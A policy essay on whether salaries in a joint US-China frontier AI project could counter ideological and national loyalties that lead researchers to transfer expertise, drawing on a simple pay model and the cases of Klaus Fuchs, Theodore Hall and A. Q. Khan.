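# Ideology and national loyalty as motives for transferring expertise, and what payment can do about them

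## What an inclusion payment is meant to do, and the motives it may meet

Expertise transfer is the movement of knowledge or skill from one country's programme to another's, by any route. Governments have worried about it for as long as they have run secret weapons programmes, because a scientist can carry much of a design in memory. Artificial intelligence has revived the worry. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable models (frontier AI), and the people who know how to build them often change employers, sometimes across borders.

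One suggestion is for several states to develop frontier AI together in a joint project that would employ researchers from a rival state. An inclusion payment is the salary, grants or other material benefits that these researchers would receive for working there. Someone with a good position in the joint project has less reason to build the same thing for their home state, meaning the country to which they have a prior tie of citizenship, birth or family. The home state then has fewer people to build it with.

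The usual objection is that money cannot buy off loyalty. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed American atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, acted out of belief, and a better salary would presumably not have stopped him. That may be true of loyal people in general, or only of a few. The objection also combines several claims about how payment affects a loyal person, and evidence for one can have no bearing on the others.

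### The precedent from the 1990s

The idea comes from Western grants to ex-Soviet scientists who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, their salaries plummeted and their jobs became less secure, and Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge to states seeking such weapons. The governments therefore paid them to do peaceful work, partly through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which dates from 1994 and grew out of the American Nunn-Lugar programme for securing Soviet weapons. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, judged the assistance a success overall, although a fifth of the scientists they surveyed said they would still consider working in a "rogue" state.

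The grants are a weaker precedent than they look, because patriotism, which helped them, would work against an inclusion payment. The grants kept Russians employed in Russia, so a patriotic physicist could take the money and go on living and working at home. An inclusion payment would go to a researcher for working outside the home state's own programme.

### What current proposals offer

No joint frontier project between rival states exists, and the politics of 2026 do not favour one. In May OpenAI floated a global AI governance body that would include China, but White House officials had previously indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its 29 founding members include Russia and Brazil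 but not the US, the UK or the EU, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026).

There are many proposed designs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several treaty proposals that would reserve the most powerful models for one international laboratory. More recent designs vary considerably in what they would give a rival.

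The most direct proposal is for a US-China laboratory. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) would merge two of the most successful American and Chinese developers, for instance OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a company called OpenSeek. Each government would get its own version of every model and roughly half of the computing power for running it. Researchers from both countries would get the highest pay, the most impressive colleagues and the most extensive resources. The pay is meant to recruit them. Goldstein and Salib don't want to stop ideas from passing between the two sides, and write that between rivals who need joint progress "leaks are a feature." They worry instead that a state might build a better model in secret and share an inferior one. Their answer is to keep the joint laboratory ahead of everyone else, which requires the best people. An inclusion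 payment would matter to the plan because it could help recruit those people, though Goldstein and Salib do not put it in those terms.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives more detail about states but doesn't discuss individuals, and a Chinese researcher would get nothing directly under its proposal. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founding members, all US allies, would together hold 15%. China could join later by buying into a further 23%, and would then receive votes, the right to buy advanced chips and profits in proportion to its stake. If it stayed out but stopped training frontier models, it would still get part of a 10% stake set aside for countries in good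 standing, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

A third design is a halt that might end in a joint project. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the US and China would lead a ban on large training runs and on research towards superintelligence. Member states could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision. Researchers would face interviews, monitoring of their employment and penalties for forbidden work. Only the commentary discusses payment. It cites the ISTC as a sign that incentives for experts who lose their jobs can complement penalties. It also cites Project Overcast, the secret American programme that hired German rocket engineers after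 the Second World War, as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. The commentary suggests financial incentives for whistleblowers too, but it doesn't propose a scale of pay.

Other proposals would exclude rivals altogether. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a project of the US and its allies, and calls a US-China project neither feasible nor desirable because the risk of espionage and model theft is too high. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized powers build a project without the US or China. They would "call home" researchers with substantial salaries, exciting work and the chance to serve their homelands. This would be an inclusion payment in reverse, with money and loyalty both drawing researchers to the project. The paper notes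 that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the US and China, but that figure counts ties to those countries and doesn't measure willingness to move.

Goldstein and Salib's plan does propose paying a rival state's researchers well. But none of these designs offers individuals pay to keep their knowledge from reaching their home country.

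### How expertise leaves

Expertise can leave a project by three routes, and a payment bears on each of them differently.

Covert transfer means secretly passing on protected information held by one's employer while still working there. It is a crime almost everywhere. A researcher who is well paid and apparently content can still do it for years.

Return means moving openly and lawfully to one's home state with what one has learned. It can have strategic effects that nobody intended. The Federation of American Scientists describes the case of Erdal Arıkan, an information theorist who left positions in the US and went back to Turkey because he lacked American funding for long-term theoretical research. Some years later the Chinese company Huawei approached him, took up his work and became the leading supplier of wireless technology. This account is part of an argument for more research funding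 and should be read with that in mind, but if it is accurate, money at the right moment might have been enough to keep him in the US.

The fear in the 1990s was that experts would sell their knowledge to a third state, a country that was neither their home nor their employer. Loyalty to the home state often discourages such sales, since the buyer may not be its ally.

The movement of people matters so much because of tacit knowledge, skill that a person learns by doing and that documents do not fully convey. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses definitions from the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, in which explicit knowledge is information or instructions that can be put into words or symbols, and so stored in a file. Tacit knowledge has never been put into that form, and perhaps cannot be, so others can get it only by bringing in someone who has it or working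 alongside them. Studies of ordinary industry support this. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) recounts how firms acquire know-how by hiring engineers from better-informed rivals, a pattern known as learning by hiring.

Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law can protect specific information, but according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) they do not stop general methods and know-how from spreading as AI researchers change jobs. A government that wants to keep researchers from returning home therefore has to forbid the move or make staying more attractive.

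However, not everything a researcher knows is tacit. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the RAND research institute, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) study the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They find that some of these can be conveyed in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, so nobody has to migrate to transfer them. People also disagree about how much there is to transfer. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce", since models that anyone can download are not far behind the closed ones.

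Expertise loses value as it becomes widely known. *Selling the Stock, Not the Cream* (2026) traces a premium for knowledge the West lacked among Soviet scientists who emigrated in the 1990s, which fell to zero once their methods were generally known. A joint project might have to outbid the home state only for as long as its researchers know something the home state does not, and in AI that period could be short.

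### Why people carry it

A payment most plainly addresses the desire for money. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) predicts that AI experts will drift to the countries with the greatest rewards and the most powerful computing infrastructure, making export controls largely ineffective over time. If most researchers move for these reasons, a rich joint project faces little risk that they will take their expertise elsewhere.

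Ideology is commitment to a political cause, which need not be that of one's own country. Fuchs was a German refugee with British citizenship, as Belfield notes, and he served neither Germany nor Britain. National loyalty is attachment to the home state, and it can survive dislike of the government in power. The two can look identical from the outside, but a joint project's mission might satisfy someone motivated by ideology and not someone motivated by national loyalty.

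Prestige can draw an expert to either a national programme or an international team. Heading a national programme brings recognition that a place on a large international team may not, but working at the best laboratory in the world is also prestigious. Grievance is anger at an employer or host country, for example over a missed promotion or years of suspicion. Pay can ease that anger, but does little if the grievance is about respect.

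Family ties bring people home for non-political reasons, such as ageing parents or a spouse's career. They also expose people to coercion. Belfield notes that many government facilities turn away applicants with close friends or family in adversarial states, because threats against them could be used to blackmail the employee. Experts may be in danger themselves. Frazier (2025) takes Israel's attacks on at least ten Iranian nuclear scientists as a warning that AI specialists are also exposed as geopolitical targets. A home state can also forbid its citizens to take part. Forethought lists a ban on working in US-based AI projects among the threats other countries could make against Washington.

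A person's nationality doesn't reveal whether they have any of these motives. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds. That figure measures how many have a tie to one possible home state, but not how many feel bound by it.

### A simple model of pay

A little algebra shows what the payment has to overcome. Take a researcher who can work in the joint project or go home, and express everything in money per year. Let w be pay inside the project and b the worth to them of its other benefits, such as colleagues, computing power and a pleasant city. Let m be pay at home and L the worth to them of serving the home state. The researcher stays if

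w + b ≥ m + L

The smallest payment that keeps them, the reservation payment, is therefore m + L − b.

Suppose, using invented figures, that pay at home is $1.0m, serving the home state is worth $0.5m to the researcher, and the other benefits inside are worth $0.3m. The reservation payment is then 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = $1.2m. In this example, loyalty raises the researcher's price by $0.5m, but the researcher can still be bought.

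Most of the motives fit into the model. National loyalty belongs in L, and so does ideology when the cause it serves is the home state. Family ties at home raise the price in the same way. A grievance against the project lowers b, and good colleagues raise it. Coercion acts like a large L, except that the person under threat would be glad to be free of the threat.

On the same figures, the task was much easier in the 1990s. Suppose a third state offers a Russian scientist $1.0m, and that civilian work in Russia still counts as serving Russia. The L of $0.5m now favours staying, so the grant need only be 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 = $0.2m. With the same strength of loyalty, the inclusion payment has to be six times as large as the grant. Success with grants is therefore weak evidence that inclusion payments would work.

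A joint project could probably afford the larger sum. Scher and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical reports on three Chinese models: 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2, or 544 people in all. At the invented $1.2m each, they would cost about $650m a year. Abecassis and colleagues project a hardware cost of $20.6bn for the leading computing cluster of 2028, so the wage bill would be small by comparison. Star researchers can attract much higher offers. Meta reportedly offered one of them $250m over four years, according to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, which comes to more than $60m a year. An L of half a million is negligible beside such an offer, and the difficulty in keeping such a person might come from other employers and not from the homeland at all.

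### Four ways payment can fail

In the mildest case of failure, L is finite but too large to match. A researcher who values serving the home state at $50m a year has a reservation payment of $50.7m on the figures above. The project could pay that to a handful of people but not to hundreds. It also cannot observe anyone's L, and patriots have a strong incentive to exaggerate theirs in a salary negotiation. Paying everybody a single high rate would overpay most of the staff. Someone with no loyalty to the home state would have stayed for $0.7m.

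For some people L may have no price. The formula then gives no answer, because no sum of money is comparable to what they would be giving up. Psychologists use the term sacred value for something that its holder says should not be given up however great the benefits. A sacred value can be hard to tell from a very high price, since a refusal of $2m is consistent with both. The difference matters for policy because a higher offer may persuade someone with a high price but only wastes time on someone with a sacred value.

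The offer itself may also raise L. A researcher who had thought little about patriotism may see a large sum from a rival government as an attempt to buy them, and feel more bound to the home state. Suppose each dollar of pay adds 50 cents to L. The reservation payment doubles, from $1.2m to $2.4m, because the resentment caused by each increase offsets half of it. If each dollar adds a full dollar or more, no payment works, and the project would have done better not to mention money. A generous offer does harm in this case, which it would not if L were large but fixed.

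In the remaining failure, the person takes the pay and passes on the knowledge anyway. The model so far is based on the assumption that a person can't both stay inside and serve the home state. That is true if serving it means returning home, but someone who transfers knowledge covertly can do both. A loyal researcher on $1.2m can keep the salary and benefits and also have the satisfaction of serving the home state.

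Pay can deter this only through what the researcher stands to lose. Suppose the chance of detection in a year is q, and anyone caught loses the job and goes home to earn m. The researcher does better by staying honest only if q × (w + b − m) is greater than L, which means that w has to exceed m − b + L/q. With an invented detection chance of one in ten, dividing by q turns the $0.5m of loyalty into $5.0m and raises the payment needed from $1.2m to $5.7m. If the researcher also dreads prison as much as a loss of $4.5m, the payment needed falls back to $1.2m. Monitoring can help by raising q, and vetting by keeping out people with a high L.

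If one in a hundred of those 544 contributors had a loyalty that no salary could overcome, that would be about five people. Any one of them could pass on an insight that fits into a conversation, without leaving their job. Tacit knowledge would be harder to transfer, because five returning researchers are a small team and would need colleagues, chips and time to rebuild what they had left.

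## Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who passed atomic secrets out of belief

Klaus Fuchs passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union for about seven and a half years while keeping his salary and his colleagues' trust. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist, also passed secrets from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Neither seems to have done it for money. Fuchs is a good case for testing the claim that money cannot buy off loyalty, because his confession and notes from his Soviet file both survive.

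### From the German Communist Party to Harwell

Fuchs grew up in Germany, the son of a socialist pastor. As a student he supported the Social Democrats, but according to The New York Review of Books he broke with them in 1932, when they backed Paul von Hindenburg for president. He joined the Communists because he thought they were the only party still committed to fighting the Nazis. When Hitler took power, Fuchs went into hiding, escaped to Paris and in September 1933 reached England, where he trained as a theoretical physicist.

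Britain interned Fuchs as an enemy alien in 1940 and sent him to Canada. A few months after his release in January 1941, the physicist Rudolf Peierls hired him in Birmingham to help with calculations for an atomic bomb. When Fuchs learned the purpose of the work, he contacted the Soviets through another communist. He was already spying when he became a British citizen.

In late 1943 Fuchs went to New York with a British team to work on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. His American courier, Harry Gold, collected papers from him about diffusion and, later, about the plutonium bomb. In the London Review of Books, Max Perutz, who had been interned with Fuchs and attended his physics lectures in the camp, lists some of what Fuchs handed over, including the approximate amount of plutonium required and the principle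 of the explosive lenses that compress it.

Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the country's atomic research laboratory. By then he had lost contact with the Soviets, and he asked German communists in London to help him find "Soviet people" again, according to notes from KGB files in *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated* (Vassiliev, 2007). Meetings resumed in 1947 and ended in 1949. American codebreakers then deciphered a wartime Soviet cable that led investigators to him. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison.

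### The confession

The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses* prints part of the statement that Fuchs dictated on 27 January 1950. He said he had originally meant only to tell the Russians that an atomic bomb was being developed. They wanted more details, and he agreed to supply them. At first he gave mainly the results of his own research. At Los Alamos he gave them the principle of the plutonium bomb's design, which he called the worst thing he had done. At Harwell he grew uneasy and began to "sift" the information, though he could not say exactly when, because the process "went up and down with my inner struggles."

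Another passage, which the prosecution read out in court, explains how he managed to live this way. It is reprinted in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Fuchs said he had divided his mind into two compartments. In one he made friends and was the man he wanted to be, and he relied on the other to step in if he came close to giving himself away. He called this "controlled schizophrenia." During the war he had complete confidence in Soviet policy. Afterwards he came to disapprove of much that the Soviet government did, but he still believed that it would build a new world and that he would take part in it. In the end he decided that he could not go on handing over information for years without being sure that doing so was right.

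The Soviet file supports some of this. Fuchs said that he missed one meeting because he was ill and decided not to go to the next. Vassiliev records that he failed to appear on 25 June 1949 and on the backup date a week later. That was about two months before the FBI identified him, so being confronted by investigators wasn't why he stopped. He may still have been afraid, since three junior researchers at Harwell had lost their jobs in 1948 amid a purge of suspected communists.

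It is harder to judge how selective Fuchs was about what he passed on. Michael Perrin, the scientist who took down the technical part of the confession, was impressed by how much Fuchs had withheld after the war. But even if he was being selective by 1948, he still passed on a great deal. According to the Soviet file, he supplied valuable material on the hydrogen bomb in March 1948, on British reactors and plutonium separation that July, and on newly tested American bombs in February 1949.

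### The money he refused and the £100 he took

Soviet intelligence tried to pay Fuchs several times. In February 1945 Gold offered him $1,000, half as an allowance and half as a bonus. Fuchs refused, saying that he was making all he needed and that the Soviets needed the money more. The one favour he asked was that someone find and destroy the Gestapo's file on him when troops reached Kiel and Berlin.

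The exception came in London in September 1947. Fuchs's new contact, Alexander Feklisov, said that circumstances had changed because Fuchs would now be supporting his father and a brother with tuberculosis, and handed him two packets of £100. Fuchs took them and was silent for a moment. He had read in an official account of the case of Allan Nunn May, another atomic spy, that Soviet officers gave informants money to bind them morally. He said that he was not afraid of this and would accept the money "to prove my loyalty." When he learned how much it was, he gave back £100 because such a large sum would be noticeable.

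The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported that Fuchs accepted small amounts for expenses, so The Wire's review of Nancy Thorndike Greenspan's biography of him is wrong to say that he received no payments. The sums were trivial compared with the secrets he passed. The committee described token payments as standard Soviet practice, meant to make agents easier to blackmail and to mark their subservience. Fuchs understood this practice but treated the money as a sign of the loyalty he already felt.

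These refusals are good evidence that Fuchs did not spy for money, but weaker evidence that money could not have stopped him. The state he wanted to help was offering to pay him for something he was already doing for free. Nobody offered him a large sum to stay honest, which is what an inclusion payment would amount to.

### How much time the Soviet programme saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, each thought Fuchs might have brought the Soviet bomb forward by about a year. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs and three others together had saved the Soviets at least 18 months. Soviet physicists later told Peierls that Fuchs alone had saved them one to two years.

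Other estimates are much higher. William Laurence, the science writer of the *New York Times*, thought the Soviets had gained at least three years and possibly ten. Fuchs himself said "several years", according to a report by FBI director J. Edgar Hoover quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*.

Perutz distrusts all such figures. Research does not move in a straight line, he argues, and a single mistake can hold up a whole programme. German physicists failed to start a sustained chain reaction during the war because they got one vital quantity wrong. Without Fuchs, the Soviets might have been stuck for many more years. This is a fair objection to any precise number, but the people closest to the work on both sides mostly estimated one to two years. Fuchs could not know what the Soviets would have worked out for themselves, and Laurence, who had visited Los Alamos during the war, was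 a journalist, not a physicist.

Much of the saving probably came from avoiding dead ends. The United States had built three uranium plants, each using a different process, before it was clear that gaseous diffusion, which Fuchs had worked on, was far superior. Victor Weisskopf, a colleague at Los Alamos, told the FBI that Fuchs could have helped the Soviets most by telling them which lines of research to ignore. He thought that only a highly skilled scientist could have absorbed such information by word of mouth, but that a few pages of notes would have conveyed the essentials of the bomb. Soviet engineers still had to build the plants and do the tacit part of the work themselves.

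### Theodore Hall's fear of an American monopoly

Hall was 19 and working at Los Alamos when he approached the Soviets in late 1944. He didn't explain himself in public until 1997, when he was 71 and living in England. In a written statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*, he said he had worried about what an American monopoly of atomic weapons might lead to if a depression followed the war. He made clear that he thought at the time the world would be safer if Moscow had the bomb too, but he did not admit to any specific act of espionage.

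The details come from Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, the journalists to whom Hall gave his statement. By their account, Hall wrote a description of implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core. His former Harvard roommate, Saville Sax, carried it to a Soviet contact in New York. Hall passed on more information twice in 1945. Albright and Kunstel believe that the Soviets first learned of implosion from him, not from Fuchs.

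Hall was concerned for the Soviet Union before he knew what he would be working on. The Nation reports that at Harvard he and Sax were already troubled that an ally was being left out of some new weapon. In the summer of 1944, with the German army retreating, Hall began to fear that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union.

Hall expected the army to draft him and keep him in the same job at a lower salary, his Soviet contact wrote in a report reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but the authorities never charged him, according to the Nuclear Museum.

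### Whether other atomic spies took money

Several other spies also passed atomic secrets out of belief. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist and committed communist, gave the Soviets a report on atomic energy and samples of uranium. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wrote that the Soviets made him take $500. John Cairncross, an early source on the British project, was a secret Communist Party member, according to an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project. A party member code-named Eric, who worked in a Cambridge laboratory, wrote a report on the British and American projects on his own initiative and asked a friend to pass it on.

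David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, is a mixed case. He had joined the Young Communist League at 16, but he also willingly accepted $850 for information, and the committee thought money might have been a distinct factor. Gold, who visited Greenglass and his wife in June 1945, reported that they were happy to receive a considerable sum.

One physicist, whom Moscow called Quantum, seems to have been interested mainly in money. In 1943 Moscow suggested telling him that he might be paid according to the importance of his information, because he was short of cash. A few months later, according to Vassiliev, it judged him unreliable because he was "swayed only by money".

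Most of this small group spied out of belief, partly because of how the Soviets recruited. They approached May knowing that he was an ardent communist, and they picked Greenglass partly for his communist connections. A service that looked for scientists with debts instead of communist ties might have recruited spies with other motives.

### Why a salary did not prevent it

Fuchs's position was much like that of a researcher inside a joint project. According to the FBI's file, the British employed him throughout his work on the American project and paid his salary for at least most of that time. The Americans cleared him because Britain vouched for him. Hans Bethe, his superior at Los Alamos, considered him one of the most valuable people in the division and absolutely loyal. At Harwell he was a senior official and strict about security. His secure job gave him access to secrets and a good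 reputation, both of which helped him spy.

Fuchs and Hall earned ordinary salaries that nobody had set to outweigh another loyalty, so their spying does not prove that higher pay would have failed. Fuchs also had little reason to fear detection before 1949, and in the earlier model a low chance of detection multiplies the pay required.

Fuchs had a lot to lose besides his salary. He said in his confession that he loved the work at Harwell, and he had close friends there. He also arranged his private life around spying. When Feklisov asked in 1948 whether he expected to marry, Fuchs joked that in his situation he tried not to fall too deeply in love. He probably would not have given up spying for a modest raise, but a very large one combined with close monitoring might have stopped him.

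Better vetting might have been cheaper than payment. British officials knew in 1941 that the Gestapo had named Fuchs as a communist, but they had no way to check the report. Max Born, his supervisor in Edinburgh, later wrote that Fuchs had never concealed his convictions. A wartime project could have excluded known communists and still found enough physicists. A joint project that sets out to hire a rival state's researchers is less able to exclude people for their loyalties, because all of them have known ties to the rival.

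### Monopoly and exclusion

Hall's stated motive suggests a remedy other than pay. If he feared that one country would have a monopoly of the bomb, bringing the Soviet Union into the project would have removed the reason for his fear. Fuchs had a related complaint, as he believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to the death. Dick White, who led both of Britain's main intelligence services at different times, thought that the decision to withhold vital information from an ally had angered Fuchs. The Wire quotes White as calling Fuchs's motives "relatively speaking pure".

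The complaint had some basis in fact. Britain sent the Soviet Union large quantities of weapons but tried to withhold its most advanced radar. An open agreement to share atomic research would also have left less for a spy to pass on. On this argument, only the terms offered to the Soviet state mattered, and no payment to either physicist could have replaced them.

The argument is considerably weaker for Fuchs than for Hall. Fuchs had been a communist since the early 1930s, several years before nuclear fission was discovered, so he was committed to the Soviet cause before there was an atomic monopoly to oppose. He defended the Soviet invasion of Finland in 1939, when the Soviet Union was not yet an ally being denied atomic secrets. When he made contact in 1941, the United States had no bomb and he was working on a British project. *The Man Who Stole the H-Bomb*, a 1970s newspaper article from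 Papers Past, quotes him as confessing that the weapon was too dangerous to leave in the hands of one nation. The passage read in court gives a different reason, his complete confidence in Soviet policy.

Fuchs's conduct after the war also suggests that he wanted more than to prevent an American monopoly on atomic weapons. In 1946 he sought out Soviet intelligence again, and he went on to pass it secrets about British reactors. If the Soviet Union had been a partner, Fuchs might have had no need to reveal the shared research, but he would probably have been willing to reveal whatever Britain and the United States kept for themselves.

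Hall's case is better, but many scientists shared his fear of an American monopoly and hardly any acted on it as he did. Niels Bohr, Leo Szilard and Joseph Rotblat all had the same fear, and Bohr urged President Roosevelt to share information. Martin Deutsch, a physicist at Los Alamos, told the FBI that almost every scientist there had joined in discussions about whether to inform the Russians. Some argued that if Washington was not wise enough to inform them, scientists should. Fuchs was the only person Deutsch could remember staying out of these discussions.

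In the autumn of 1945 an association of Los Alamos scientists sent the US government a memorandum calling for international control of atomic weapons and for sharing their secrets with other countries. Most of the laboratory's prominent scientists signed it. Fuchs gave the Soviets a copy and told them it reflected the views of 95% of the scientific and technical staff. Including the Soviet Union in such an arrangement would have addressed a concern that most of his colleagues shared, but nearly all of them would have kept the secrets even without it.

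### How Harwell changed Fuchs

Fuchs said that before he joined the bomb project, most of the English people he knew well were on the left and shared some of his philosophy. At Harwell he met "English people of all kinds", and saw in many of them a firmness that allowed them to lead decent lives. He didn't know where it came from. He also said he had come to love the work, and worried about the harm his departure would do to the laboratory and his friends.

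This suggests that loyalty can shift through daily contact, and a joint project would provide plenty of it. Soviet intelligence drew a similar conclusion. Ursula Kuczynski, who had been Fuchs's contact in England during the war, blamed his confession on political weakness and thought she could have prevented it by giving him more political education. Vassiliev notes that in April 1950 Moscow told its officers to have a long, friendly political conversation at every meeting with an agent, evidently because it feared losing others in the same way.

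But friendship changed Fuchs slowly, and not by itself. He had been close to the Peierls family since the Birmingham years, and the Deutsches often had him to their home in Los Alamos while he was passing on the bomb's design. Keeping his life in two compartments allowed him to be fond of people and deceive them. His behaviour changed only after he had begun to doubt Soviet policy, and by then the Soviets had the most important information. A joint project that relied on friendship to win over someone like him could lose its main secrets long before that worked.

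The change may not have lasted either. Britain took away his citizenship, which hurt him, and on his release in 1959 he went to East Germany to join his father. He became deputy director of a nuclear research institute near Dresden. Perutz writes that by the 1980s he was an honoured citizen with no remaining doubts about the party line, and that he told a visiting colleague that the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov deserved harsher punishment than exile. Perhaps his loyalties followed his surroundings, first in Britain and then in East Germany, or he had exaggerated his affection for the English to the people deciding what to do with him.

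### What two cases can establish

Fuchs and Hall show that a scientist can covertly transfer expertise without wanting money, but two cases can't establish how common this is. The wartime project employed around 200,000 people, though the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought only a few hundred of them knew enough to give the Soviets information of sweeping importance. A handful of spies among those few hundred is alarming, but the group is too small and unusual to give a rate for other times and professions. Starting with A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who mixed nationalism, prestige and profit, would leave a different impression, and only a count across many spies can correct for the choice of example.

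Case histories also leave out people who were deterred by having a good job. A physicist who considered contacting the Soviets in 1944 but decided he had too much to lose would have left no file and attracted no biographer. We know about Fuchs because his salary did not deter him, and we could not learn how often pay succeeds from even a hundred histories like his.

Their motives are uncertain, because people who have been caught have reasons to present themselves well. According to The National Archives, Fuchs's conviction rested solely on his confession. He hoped the court would give him credit for cooperating, and seems to have thought at first that he could return to Harwell. Idealism followed by remorse was the most sympathetic account he could give. Hall was never charged, but he was explaining a decision he had made more than fifty years earlier, at 19, and by then the Cold War had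 ended without a nuclear war.

Evidence from before the arrest is more reliable because Fuchs did not yet have a court to impress. Five years before the trial, Gold reported that Fuchs had refused $1,000, although Soviet officers had their own reasons to describe an agent as devoted. Born's recollections also support the view that Fuchs was a convinced communist. Fuchs's anger at the treatment of an ally matters most to the argument for including a rival state, but the main evidence for it is what he said after he was caught.

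## A. Q. Khan's mixture of nationalism, prestige and profit

Abdul Qadeer Khan left a career in the Netherlands in 1975 to help Pakistan build an atomic bomb. From the mid-1980s he offered the same technology to other states. His move to Pakistan seems to show that money does not matter to a loyal scientist, but his later sales seem to contradict this. By then he was famous and ran his own laboratory, so his motives may well have changed.

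### A Pakistani metallurgist at a European consortium

Khan was born in Bhopal, in British India, in 1936 and moved to Pakistan at sixteen. He went to Europe in 1961, studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, and married a Dutch woman. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that did work for Urenco, the consortium in which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were developing gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the lighter kind of uranium, and they can make either reactor fuel or bomb material.

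Urenco was a sensitive project run jointly by three governments, and anyone from a fourth country needed permission from a committee of the three. According to Albright's *Peddling Peril*, a history of nuclear smuggling, FDO avoided the committee by describing Khan's job as metallurgy that required access only to low-level secrets. His supporters at the firm also told security officers that he had lived in Europe for eleven years and wanted to settle in the West, but nobody checked whether he ever applied for citizenship.

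Khan soon saw far more than his clearance allowed. He first visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting work, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). In late 1974 Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate German centrifuge designs and left him unsupervised with them for 16 days.

### The letter to Bhutto

Khan's nationalism was visible long before Pakistan had any reason to pay him. In 1965 he wrote to Dutch newspapers to defend Pakistan after seeing a documentary that blamed it for that year's war with India. In December 1971 India defeated Pakistan in two weeks, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. Khan, then in Belgium, later said he had watched the humiliation of the surrendered soldiers "with horror". India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. That September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his help,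 and they met in Karachi in December.

Khan also showed wounded pride from the start. Pollack (2012), in *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan*, notes that Khan complained in the letter about a Pakistani steel mill not offering him a job in 1967.

Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited Khan soon after he joined FDO and told him to stay for a couple of years. There is some support for this, since a Dutch centrifuge employee who visited suppliers in Germany and Switzerland in 1974 found that Khan had already been making inquiries there. But Dutch investigators concluded in a secret 1979 inquiry that Pakistan was unlikely to have planted him. Even if Pakistan approached him first, that would not show that he wanted money.

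### What he took and what he gave up

Khan used two of the routes by which expertise can leave a project, covert transfer and departure. During 1975 he took packets of classified drawings home and reportedly sent a steady stream of secrets to a Pakistani official in Brussels. On 15 December he flew to Pakistan with his family, supposedly on holiday, and did not come back.

Khan took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. In 2005 a Dutch radio programme reported that he had taken much more advanced technology than the public knew, and that the Dutch government had kept this from parliament since 1979 (VPRO, *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe*, 2005).

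The supplier list may have mattered as much as the designs. Pakistani industry could not make the precision parts, and Khan later wrote that the project would have collapsed early without foreign suppliers. His experience was also rare. Wisconsin Project's *Dr. Abdul Qadeer Khan* quotes his boast that the scientists he recruited had never heard of a centrifuge, although some had doctorates.

Even so, Khan had not brought home everything he needed. In early 1976 he wrote to Frits Veerman, a former colleague at FDO, asking him to help collect papers from his office. In another letter he urgently asked for technical information and hinted at money and a free trip to Pakistan, according to Rediff. Veerman refused to collect the papers. Khan evidently thought money might persuade other people to share their expertise, whatever his own motives were.

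Khan made a financial sacrifice by moving to Pakistan. In his newspaper column *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*, he recalls leaving a good job with excellent prospects, children in a Dutch school and parents-in-law who lived nearby. By his own account, he started in Pakistan on 3,000 rupees a month, about $300 at the time, and waited six months for his first pay. In the terms of the earlier model, serving Pakistan must have been worth more to him than everything he gave up by leaving. Keeping him would therefore have taken more than he already had, but how much more is unknown because nobody offered him more to stay.

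Khan also probably gave up less by leaving than his column suggests. He presents the move as a sudden decision made at Bhutto's request, wrongly dates it to 1976, and does not mention spying. In October 1975 FDO had moved him to less sensitive work because the Dutch authorities suspected him. He knew that they were watching him, so his excellent prospects were probably gone by the time he left. For most of that year he had, like Fuchs, kept his salary while spying, so he had not had to choose between his pay and his country.

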